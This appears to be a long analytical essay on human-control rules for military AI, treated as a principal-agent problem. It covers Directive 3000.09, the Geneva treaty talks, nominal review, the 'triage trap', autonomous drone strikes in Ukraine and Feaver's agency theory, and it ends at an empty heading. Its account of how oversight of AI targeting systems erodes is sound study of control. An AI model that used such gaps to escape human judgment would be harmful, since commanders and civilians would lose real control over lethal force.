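# Will soldiers follow rules that require human control of military AI? The principal-agent problem

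## Who sets human-control rules and who has to follow them

Human-control rules are the laws, directives, orders and contract terms that require a person to judge, approve or supervise a use of force that involves artificial intelligence (AI). Governments write them because armed forces now use software to find and rank targets and, in some weapons, to choose and attack them. The people who write these rules almost never have to carry them out in combat. Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another to do something in a particular way but cannot fully see what the other does.

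### The chain behind one strike

In a hypothetical strike by an American unit, software analyzes drone video and intercepted radio traffic and marks a farmhouse as an enemy command post. An operator looks at the mark on her screen and approves it, and a crew fires a missile.

The operator's approval comes at the end of a long chain of delegation. Congress pays for the weapon and passes the laws that govern its use. The president and the Secretary of Defense (in other countries, a prime minister and a defence minister) turn law into policy, including the requirement that a human exercise judgment over the use of force. The senior officer in charge of US forces in the region, known as a combatant commander, turns policy into orders and decides which ranks may approve which targets. A task force commander passes some of that authority to a unit commander, who runs the targeting room, sets its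 shifts and routines, and gives the operator the authority to approve.

Each handover is a delegation. The one who issues the rule and relies on others to carry it out is the principal, and the one who must carry it out is the agent. (Writers on AI often use "agent" for a piece of software. The agent in this problem is always a human commander or operator.)

Delegation causes trouble because the unit commander cannot watch everything and does not know everything. The log shows that the operator approved the farmhouse as a target at 14:02, but not whether she studied the video for four minutes or pressed the key after four seconds. Economists call this hidden action, meaning that the principal cannot see what the agent did. The operator also knows things that the commander does not, for instance that haze blurred the picture or that a truck full of people had pulled up shortly before. This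 is hidden information, and without it he could not tell whether her approval was sensible even if he watched her every keystroke. Hidden information also includes the agent's character, since a commander filling the night shift does not know for certain who will take the check seriously.

The unit commander is both a principal and an agent. The operator has to follow his routines, and he is responsible to the task force commander for making sure that his unit follows the rule. The task force commander knows even less about the farmhouse than he does, yet the unit commander has to vouch to him for conduct that he did not witness himself. Every rank between the minister and the operator is both principal and agent in this way, so a report of compliance reaches the top through several people who each relied on someone else's word.

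The principal-agent problem also exists above the military, between Congress and the Secretary of Defense. In June 2026, the White House ordered a quick rewrite of the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, to ask how he would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. As a legislator, Gallego was a principal who lacked information and had to ask for it by letter. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote the policy, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the operating procedures, training and incentives that apply to troops in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

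Companies can also set human-control rules through their contracts. The AI developer Anthropic's terms included safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March after the company refused to drop those terms. A supplier in this position is a weak principal because it has no command authority over the soldiers whose conduct it wants to limit.

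### Weapons that choose and software that recommends

An operator's duties under a human-control rule depend on what the machine does. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets while a human formally decides. The farmhouse software and the Maven Smart System are both decision-support systems. Horowitz described Maven as a dashboard that combines classified and open sources for senior US commanders and may generate increasingly specific recommendations.

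Military writers sort systems by the person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in after activation.

According to Horowitz, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun whose operator can switch on an algorithm when too many missiles are coming in at once. A newer example is the loitering munition, a drone that circles an area, compares its camera images with pictures of, say, Russian tanks, and attacks when it finds a match. A radar-seeking missile is harder to classify. The pilot is "in the loop" when choosing a target radar and launching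 the missile, but the term doesn't cover what happens afterwards, when nobody supervises the missile and the radar may turn out to be on the roof of a school.

The US definitions depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A munition sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous because the formation counts as a specific group. The same munition is autonomous if the operator sends it to find any tank of a given model, because a model does not count as a specific group. Not everyone accepts this distinction. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described a gap in which no one can agree on what the term means, and argued for an update.

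The difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters a lot for compliance. With an autonomous weapon, most of the human judgment has to come early, from the people who design it, approve it and decide to switch it on. With decision support, a person by definition approves every target, but may do so without examining any of them.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The best-known human-control rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The central requirement of the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

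The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow human judgment, so a weapon can comply fully even if its operator exercises none. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both the 2012 and 2023 versions for not defining "appropriate levels", an omission that leaves much to the discretion of people lower down. Contrary to common belief, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed this out about the 2012 version, and it is also true of the 2023 text.

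An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior US defense officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends (or stop, or ask the operator), and that there are plans for realistic testing. Before fielding, they check that the controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow that judgment, and that monitoring will catch later changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

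Four categories of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles;
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
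- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming would be an example) against objects.

The directive's exclusions include cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers much decision-support software, including the program that marked the farmhouse. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right, but acknowledges that this would require a new definition.

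In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible reasons: no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the ones that did had received waivers. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the Pentagon's leaders may not find it easy either, because the military services, which want the weapons, submit them for review. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but under the text it does so when a service or agency asks. The Pentagon's leaders, the principal here, therefore leave it largely to the services, their agents, to decide when a weapon goes to review.

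Horowitz told Schneider that what keeps humans involved in battlefield decisions "actually has nothing to do with" the directive, which governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. He said human involvement in the use of force rests on separate policy and on the law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. He is mostly right, but the directive does include some rules for operations. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and within the law and their rules of engagement. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. Combatant commanders must use each weapon as it was designed, tested and approved to be used, and they need new approval to use an exempt weapon outside the limits of its exemption. But the directive doesn't specify how long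 an operator must look at a target, what evidence to examine or what to write down.

All of this describes the 2023 text, which may soon be replaced. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The memorandum came during a push for speed that also produced plans for a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The 90 days ran out in early September. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version by December 2026, though one may exist. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That doctrine describes current practice as "human in the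 loop" and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put a human on the loop.

### Meaningful human control and the Geneva talks

Campaigners and many governments prefer another standard, "meaningful human control". It has no agreed definition either, but control depends on how the person's decision relates to what the weapon then does, while the American wording concerns the judgment the person exercises. A commander might think for an hour before launching a loitering munition, and an American reviewer could reasonably call that an appropriate level of judgment. Once the munition is in the air, though, he may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where, which News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) gives as a defining feature of such weapons. That would fail a demanding reading of meaningful human control,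 despite his hour of thought.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a similar treaty. The American standard, by contrast, is a Pentagon policy. A deputy secretary can waive part of it, and a president can order officials to rewrite it within a few months.

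States have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, with a binding protocol among the options. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument completed by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution the month before.

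Around 100 countries at the talks favoured binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a measure. In principal-agent terms, a treaty would make each government answerable to the others for what its forces do, but the governments whose forces would have to change most can veto it. The law of war still binds them all, but for now any specific requirement for human control over these weapons has to come from national policy, military orders and contracts.

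### From the text to the strike

Practice can differ from official guidance even within one department. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, which the tenets encourage. The Pentagon office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

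Ten answers are a small sample, and they come from those who build systems rather than those who approve strikes. The tenets are also a non-binding memo. Still, these officials worked in peacetime offices and had time to read the guidance, and some of them told an auditor that their projects did not match it.

The operator with the farmhouse on her screen has less time and usually no auditor. If the rule requires a human to approve the target, she can satisfy it by pressing a key, whether or not she looked. The compliance gap is the difference between the judgment a rule requires and the judgment people actually exercise, and no one can tell how wide it is from the text of a directive. Why would a trained operator or commander, who knows the rule and may well agree with it, approve a target without judging it?

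## What counts as breaking a human-control rule

An operator who approves a target without judging it may not have broken any rule. Five kinds of conduct can result in less human judgment than the principal wanted: openly defying the rule, reviewing targets in name only, moving the real decision to an earlier stage that the rule doesn't cover, using discretion that the rule leaves open, and acting under an exception from a superior. They differ in who is responsible and whether anyone has broken a rule, but they can look identical in a log.

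### Forty targets in an hour

Suppose a decision-support system sends an operator forty targets in an hour and he approves them all, which gives him ninety seconds for each. Such a pace is plausible. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. That is about 71 an hour around the clock, though presumably no one person checks them all. Whether the operator has broken a rule depends on his orders, how much time he actually had and what he examined.

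An operator's orders might tell him to watch a minute of live video of each target and to reject any target with civilians nearby. He tells his shift leader that the software is better at this than he is, and approves the whole batch at once. This is open defiance, because he knows what the rule requires and makes no secret of breaking it. His commander at least finds out straight away. If the operator had approved the batch and then recorded that he had watched the videos, he would have broken the rule just as plainly and lied about it too.

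Now suppose he plays every video for the full minute, forty minutes in all, but talks to a colleague about football instead of watching, and then approves each target. This is nominal review, an approval that satisfies the wording of a rule without a real examination of the target.

Nominal review isn't always the operator's fault. If each target stays on his screen for only ten seconds, he gets less than seven minutes of looking in the whole hour. He might stare hard at every picture and still be unable to tell a supply truck from a bus. The officer who set that pace is more to blame than he is. (He might also have plenty of time, look properly and trust the software too much, which is automation bias and has different remedies.)

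In another version, the operator does his job properly and uses all ninety seconds. But that afternoon a staff officer had set the software to mark any truck within 200 metres of a rocket launcher as a military supply vehicle. The operator can confirm that he sees a truck and that it is close to a launcher, but nobody has checked whether it belongs to the army or to the farmer whose yard the launcher is standing in. By choosing that setting, the staff officer classified all forty trucks as military at a stage when no rule required human judgment.

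Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes this kind of failure in *The Triage Trap*. He argues that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a person sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine prefers. In the triage trap, the other targets never appear, and the commander can only approve the one on the screen. Talbert's evidence is thin (an exercise he took part in, and contested press reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system), but the distinction is valid without it.

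Newer software could shift even more of the decision from people to machines. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers programs that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to combine data from many sensors. In one example, a commander tells the program that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. The program analyzes all the sensor data and identifies the truck that is probably carrying the hostage. Such a program can also select which sensors to use and which readings to rely on, so a person who later approves an action against that truck is approving the result of many small judgments that no human made. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such systems.

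An officer might move a decision to an earlier stage to escape the rule. Perhaps more often, an engineer picks a default setting without realising that doing so makes a decision in advance.

Discretion looks much the same from outside. This time the order says only that the operator must exercise appropriate judgment over each target. Thirty-five of the forty targets are guns in open fields that he has been watching for two days, and he approves those in ten minutes. He spends the other fifty minutes on the five targets near houses. An auditor who timed him might object that he gave most targets only about seventeen seconds, but he used the discretion the order gave him, and probably used it better than an operator who spent ninety seconds on every target.

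In the last version, rockets start falling on the base at ten to two, and the unit commander tells the operator to skip the video check until three. If the commander has the power to suspend the check, nobody has broken a rule, even though forty targets have gone unexamined. If he doesn't, he is mainly responsible for the breach. The operator may have no way to find out whether the commander has that power, and soldiers generally have to obey orders that are not clearly unlawful.

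An exception also shows a weakness in the idea of a compliance gap, because a superior can close the gap by requiring less judgment. The forty targets approved under rocket fire got no more scrutiny than the forty that the defiant operator approved.

### Incomplete contracts and mission command

Even a longer order couldn't cover every situation. The order to watch a minute of video doesn't work on a foggy night, when the feed is down, or when a launcher will fire in thirty seconds. The operator's superiors could add a clause for each of these cases, but the enemy is working to create situations they haven't thought of.

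Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and they think nearly all contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee every situation. The parties also leave out terms they would like, such as "look carefully", because no outsider could verify afterwards whether anyone had complied. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, argued that a great deal then depends on who has the right to decide in situations the contract doesn't cover. On a night shift in a targeting room, that is usually the operator or the shift leader. A conscientious operator can use this freedom to spend ten minutes on a target near a house, but a bored one can use it to spend no time at all, and either can describe the choice as a matter of judgment.

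Armies dealt with incomplete orders long before economists named the problem. Under the doctrine of mission command, a superior explains what he wants to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets his subordinates choose the means. The US Army and many of its allies teach this doctrine, partly because communications fail and plans go wrong. A subordinate who departs from a detailed instruction to carry out her superior's intent may be following the doctrine.

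It therefore matters whether a human check is one of the means or one of the limits. A battalion commander with orders to destroy the enemy's artillery before dawn could sincerely regard the check as a means and use her discretion to drop it when it slows her down. If her orders also forbid striking anything a person has not examined, the check is a limit, and dropping it is a breach. Superiors who want the rule kept under pressure have to say which it is, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves that unclear.

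Mission command settles who may decide, but Talbert points out that it also assumes commanders can see their options. A superior gives a subordinate freedom because the subordinate is closer to the events and sees them better. If a program has already removed most of the possible targets from the subordinate's screen, the superior has in effect delegated part of the decision to whoever configured the program, and may not know who that was.

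### Can a commander exercise control in advance?

So far the human check has come just before the attack. Many weapons make that impossible, and some officers and scholars argue that it is unnecessary, because a commander can exercise the same control before launch. The argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of a human-control rule is to have a person decide what to attack and answer for the decision.
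2. A person can make that decision for many attacks at once. An artillery officer who orders fire on a trench doesn't approve each shell.
3. Limits on area, time and type of target can make the set of possible attacks so narrow that the commander would have approved every one of them.
4. The weapon stays within those limits, and nothing important changes inside them before the time runs out.

If all four are true, approval at the moment of attack would add nothing to what the commander has already decided, and a rule need not require it.

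The first two premises are fairly safe. Armed forces have long launched weapons they could not call back, and people don't say that a gunner lacks control of a shell because he can't stop it in flight. The argument also fits much current policy. Davidovic notes that the main proposals from the UN talks and from REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, call for human judgment before or when a force deploys a weapon. The time and area limits in Directive 3000.09 rest on the same idea.

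Air defense is the best case for the third and fourth premises. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that when dozens of drones arrive together, waiting for a human to approve every shot can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting a supervised system fire under rules people wrote beforehand. The interceptor targets one kind of object, in the air, for a short time, so a commander can foresee nearly everything it might hit.

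Critics reply that this makes the rule meaningless. If drawing a box on a map counts as control, almost any weapon is under human control, including one that kills everything in the box. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, makes the legal version of this objection. Once jamming cuts off a drone, he writes, only what people did before launch can count towards liability. At that point they had chosen a category of target, and the software had learned what the category looks like but had not seen the object it would attack. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, and international criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz expects that prosecutors could rarely convict a commander whose weapon killed someone unforeseeably while nobody was watching. He adds that when a mission runs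 without a communications link, no one can establish what the drone saw or aimed at, even afterwards, which, if true, means that nobody can check the fourth premise either.

Defenders of advance control have two replies. The first is that a commander who launches the weapon remains responsible for the precautions he took, a position that Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports and rejects. This seems right, but a commander can be answerable for an attack he did not control, just as an employer can be liable for an accident he did not cause. The second and better reply is that the argument justifies only boxes that satisfy the third and fourth premises. A box with a wide area, a long flight or a vague type of target fails them, so a rule based on the argument can still permit an hour over open sea and forbid an hour over a town.

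They can add that the approval they want to drop is often worth little. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to the machine. An hour of careful planning may well involve more judgment than forty nominal approvals.

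That comparison only helps if the hour of planning is careful, and planners face the same pressures. A commander can choose a large box because a small one takes longer to justify, which would be nominal review at an earlier stage. If Davidovic is right about language-model programs, the commander may also be setting his limits from a picture of the battlefield that he cannot check. Weapons that keep learning after deployment weaken the fourth premise further, because the system has changed since testers approved it. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a Homeland Security Newswire commentary, the researcher Ayeza Areej accepts limits on where and when such weapons operate but also demands continuous monitoring and a reliable way to switch them off.

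Advance control can therefore satisfy the purpose of a human-control rule, but only where the surroundings are simple and the time is short. It doesn't satisfy the wording of a rule that requires a person to confirm the target just before the strike. An officer who relies on advance control despite such a rule breaks the rule, even if the officer believes that doing so serves its purpose.

### Ukraine after the link is lost

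Drone pilots in Ukraine steer by radio, using live video from the drone's camera. Jammers block the signal, often just before the drone reaches its target, and the pilot loses both the video and the controls. Both armies have responded by putting software on the drone to finish the attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, reports that armies have so far used machine vision at scale only in that final stage, to lock onto a target an operator has already chosen.

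This common practice passes the test for advance control fairly easily. A person picked a particular vehicle seconds earlier, and the software only has to keep tracking it. Like a gunner who has already fired, the operator can't call off the attack if a child walks into view. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems regiment told New Scientist that his unit's drones lock on, track and steer themselves over the last few metres, but don't select and strike targets without an operator. His remarks were carried by 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. An officer has good reason to say this about his own unit, and nobody outside it has checked.

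A test that became public in June 2026 went much further. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about it at a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy. The test took place about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* puts it in 2024. The fullest description is in a Ukrainian article, Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, with instructions to search one section of the front and destroy whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and, according to Kokhanovskyy, found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

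The evidence for this is weak. There is no recording of the attack, and UNITED24 Media wrote in August 2026 that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence that such a weapon had killed soldiers. He makes drones and said the government was discussing looser rules with companies like his, so he had something to gain from the story. Even if the inspection found what he says, it took place after the attack, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in which other weapons could have killed the same men.

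If the account is accurate, someone may have broken a rule. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said this ban was why nobody had used the technology on a large scale. But Главком and Tom's Hardware both describe the ban as it stood in 2026, and neither reports whether it already applied in 2024. If it did, and nobody with authority had lifted it, the unit that launched the drones broke the rule. If a senior officer or the ministry approved the test, it was an exception. If the ban came later, there may have been no rule to break. UNITED24 Media reports the ministry's ban but also states that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ban is a narrow instruction with no wider policy around it, and a drone unit would then be working under a very incomplete contract.

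Advance control doesn't make the test compliant either. The operators limited the area, and a quadcopter's battery limits the time. But Kokhanovskyy said of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed", which suggests no limit on the type of target. A wounded soldier, a medic or a villager who had stayed behind could have been in the area. The unit may have known that only Russian fighters were there, in which case that knowledge provided whatever control there was.

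The rule is no clearer for later cases. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was then defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had spent several months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. According to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*, he said that the drones had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and had caused no civilian casualties. His ministry bans such attacks, so his willingness to describe them openly suggests that senior officials had allowed an exception, although he may never have issued one formally. The soldiers who launched those drones probably broke no rule. It is harder to tell what the rule requires for interceptors. Kokhanovskyy now works on automatic interception of Russia's Shahed attack drones, and 24 Канал reports that Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm the final attack. Octopus, however, reportedly needs no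 approval for each shot. Either the ministry treats the two differently or one of these descriptions is loosely worded.

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are better documented. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a gas station in the city, hit a building beside it and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites a New York Times report in which Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators who examined wreckage said that Russian operators had sent the drone to that station and left its software to choose the exact target. They think the software was searching for propane tanks.

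The drone's autonomy is an inference from the wreckage, and everyone who drew it is on the Ukrainian side, though no one seriously doubts the deaths. They reported that the drone had no antenna, flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted, and carried a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted terrain images and code showing what it had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the computers, but the photographs showed computers from two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza noticed that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* adds that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a programmed route without choosing anything. The code is much stronger evidence, if the investigators read it correctly.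 Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of its kind for a Russian drone, but in Rzeczpospolita's version she said this was true only if the findings prove correct.

The Russian operators broke no obvious human-control rule. Ukraine's ban doesn't bind them, no treaty requires a person to approve the final target, and neither The Insider nor Meduza mentions a Russian order that does. Even under the American definitions, it might be unclear whether the machine chose the target. People selected one gas station, and a lawyer could argue that its tanks were a "specific group" of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

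The law of war does bind them. It permits attacks only on military objectives, and a city gas station is normally a civilian object, though it can lose that protection if it supplies an army. Zaporizhzhia's air defense officials say that Russia deliberately used civilian targets in these trials, including fuel pumps and propane tanks, according to La Nación. If the officials are right, the operators made the worst decision of the day themselves, before launch. Under a rule requiring them to approve the final dive, they could have approved the same target again.

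## The agency model of compliance, with a worked example

An operator can follow or break a human-control rule, and her superiors can check on her or leave her alone. Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, built a theory of civilian control of the military on this idea, in a 1998 article and then at length in *Armed Servants* (2005, first published in 2003). He argues that military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

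### Working and shirking

In Feaver's theory, civilians choose how closely to watch the military. They can monitor it intrusively, with regular audits, compulsory reports and detailed control of operations, or they can pick officers they trust and rely on journalists and think tanks to raise the alarm. The military then chooses whether to work or shirk.

An officer works when he does what the civilians asked, in the way they asked for it. He shirks when he does what he prefers instead, so a general who energetically fights a campaign the president didn't want is shirking. According to Swain's *About Face* (2014), Feaver's 1998 definition of shirking also covers incompetence, insolence, and carrying out orders in a way that makes it harder for civilians to decide things later. An operator who approves forty targets without looking has shirked if her orders told her to look, even if all forty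 turn out to be enemy guns.

The choice depends on the preference gap and the expected punishment. The preference gap is the difference between how much the principal and the agent value keeping the rule, weighed against the lost speed, added risk or missed targets. Expected punishment depends on the chance that superiors discover the breach, the chance that they then punish it, and how severe the punishment is. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's book that asks whether it suits African democracies, lists the preferences he ascribes to soldiers: policies that don't risk their lives needlessly, policies that give them overwhelming superiority in battle, honour, and as little civilian interference as possible. A human check on each target takes time and gives outsiders something to audit, so it conflicts with at least two of these preferences.

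Economists who use agency theory usually assume that a principal who catches an agent cheating will punish him. Feaver's main addition is that civilians may not dare to, because the general is popular or, in some countries, because punishing the army could set off a coup. Even in a stable democracy, he writes, the power to punish depends on the military's willingness to accept punishment. He therefore limits the theory to countries whose armed forces already see themselves as the servants of civilians. *Agency Theory* disagrees, arguing that a weak government can borrow some power to punish from regional bodies such as the African Union.

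Feaver tested the theory on American history. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003), an opinion article by a scholar who had led a Marine platoon in Vietnam, summarises the results. During the Cold War, civilians and officers wanted quite different things, but the military mostly worked. Intrusive monitoring was fairly easy, and officers expected punishment because they had seen the unpopular Harry Truman fire Douglas MacArthur, a popular war hero. In the 1990s civilians still monitored intrusively, but the military shirked, mainly through leaks and foot-dragging. The two sides' preferences had moved further apart. A 1986 law had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff powerful, and the popular and politically skilled Colin Powell held the post. Officers also doubted that Bill Clinton, who had poor relations with the military, would punish anyone.

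This is suggestive, but not a hard test. Feaver developed the theory partly to explain the quarrels of the 1990s, so it had better fit them. Owens also contradicts himself, since he goes on to write that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. If that is right, a lack of monitoring could explain the shirking, and nobody needs the point about punishment. Swain applies the same theory and concludes that the military is likelier to shirk under Republican presidents, although Feaver's best example comes from a Democrat's term. (Swain concedes that his essay offers no testable hypotheses.)

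All these cases also involve generals who spent months arguing with presidents over policy. The reasoning might apply to an operator with ninety seconds per target, but her situation is very different and Feaver's evidence doesn't cover it.

### Why a government might want the laws of war

Feaver's civilians mostly rely on domestic means of control. In *War is Governance*, Benvenisti and Cohen (2014), two Israeli law professors, argue that governments also use international law to control their own armies. They begin by asking why enemies who are trying to destroy each other would agree to limit their targets and weapons.

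Reciprocity, in which each side obeys so that the other will, is a common explanation for why warring sides follow rules, but Benvenisti and Cohen think it only partly explains this. In the confusion of battle, each side tends to mistake the other's errors for deliberate violations and retaliate. Towards the end of a war, the losing side has little reason to obey rules that guarantee its defeat, and the winning side no longer fears reprisals. If both sides foresee this, they have less reason to cooperate earlier.

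Benvenisti and Cohen argue that each government needs help controlling its own troops. A president has to think about the peace that follows the war, while a soldier trying to survive the next assault may protect himself at the expense of civilians whom his government will later have to deal with. They cite data that the political scientist James Morrow collected on international wars between 1900 and 1991, in which low-ranking soldiers committed most of the violations. Senior people disobey too. In 1982 Israel's prime minister learned from an American envoy that his army had entered Beirut after his defence minister and chief of staff decided to defy his orders.

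On this account, governments will want laws of war when they expect their soldiers' goals to differ from their own, when monitoring the soldiers without help is difficult, and when outsiders can supply information or enforcement whose benefits outweigh the law's drawbacks. Victims, neutral states and the ICRC can report violations, serving as a fire alarm for a government that cannot see the battlefield. Foreign courts can try soldiers whom their own government would hesitate to prosecute. A treaty also constrains the government itself, which can't repeal it alone when an angry public demands revenge.

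Governments want to keep some discretion, though. Benvenisti and Cohen expect them to prefer "optimally imperfect" rules, which are detailed about what soldiers may do but vague about the consequences of violations. A soldier who can't tell whether a violation will lead to a trial has some reason to be careful, and the government can still decide whether to prosecute.

The historical evidence comes mostly from the 1860s and 1870s, when European states were moving to conscription, armies had grown much larger, and news from the front was travelling faster. The United States issued the Lieber Code to the Union Army in 1863, and European states agreed the first Geneva Convention in 1864 and drew up the Brussels Declaration on land warfare in 1874. Russia, which had the largest standing army, pushed for such rules. Britain, which had no conscription and fought mainly at sea, sent only a low-level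 delegation to Brussels, after the other governments had promised not to discuss naval matters.

The contrast between land and sea is the best part of this evidence. The rules for naval war stayed thin, and few witnesses survive a sinking to raise the alarm. If moral concern had driven the law, drowning sailors should have had as strong a claim to protection as wounded infantry. A simpler explanation for Britain's attitude is that it had the strongest navy and did not want limits on it. Benvenisti and Cohen also say they need only show that the law suited governments' interest in control, not that anyone adopted it for that reason, which makes their theory hard to refute.

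The fire alarm is much less useful for a human-control rule. A survivor can report that a missile destroyed a house with a family inside, but not how long the operator looked at the house. If the operator approved the strike without looking and the house really was a command post, probably nobody will complain. Benvenisti and Cohen also point out that many laws of war are clear enough at their core for a person with little legal knowledge to recognise a violation. Hardly anyone on the ground could tell whether a strike violated a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

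They expect strong armies to lose interest in new law as technology lets them watch their own soldiers and they rely more on small numbers of elite troops. That would fit the opposition of the United States, Russia and Israel to a treaty on autonomous weapons, though these countries may also just want to keep a useful weapon.

### An inspection game

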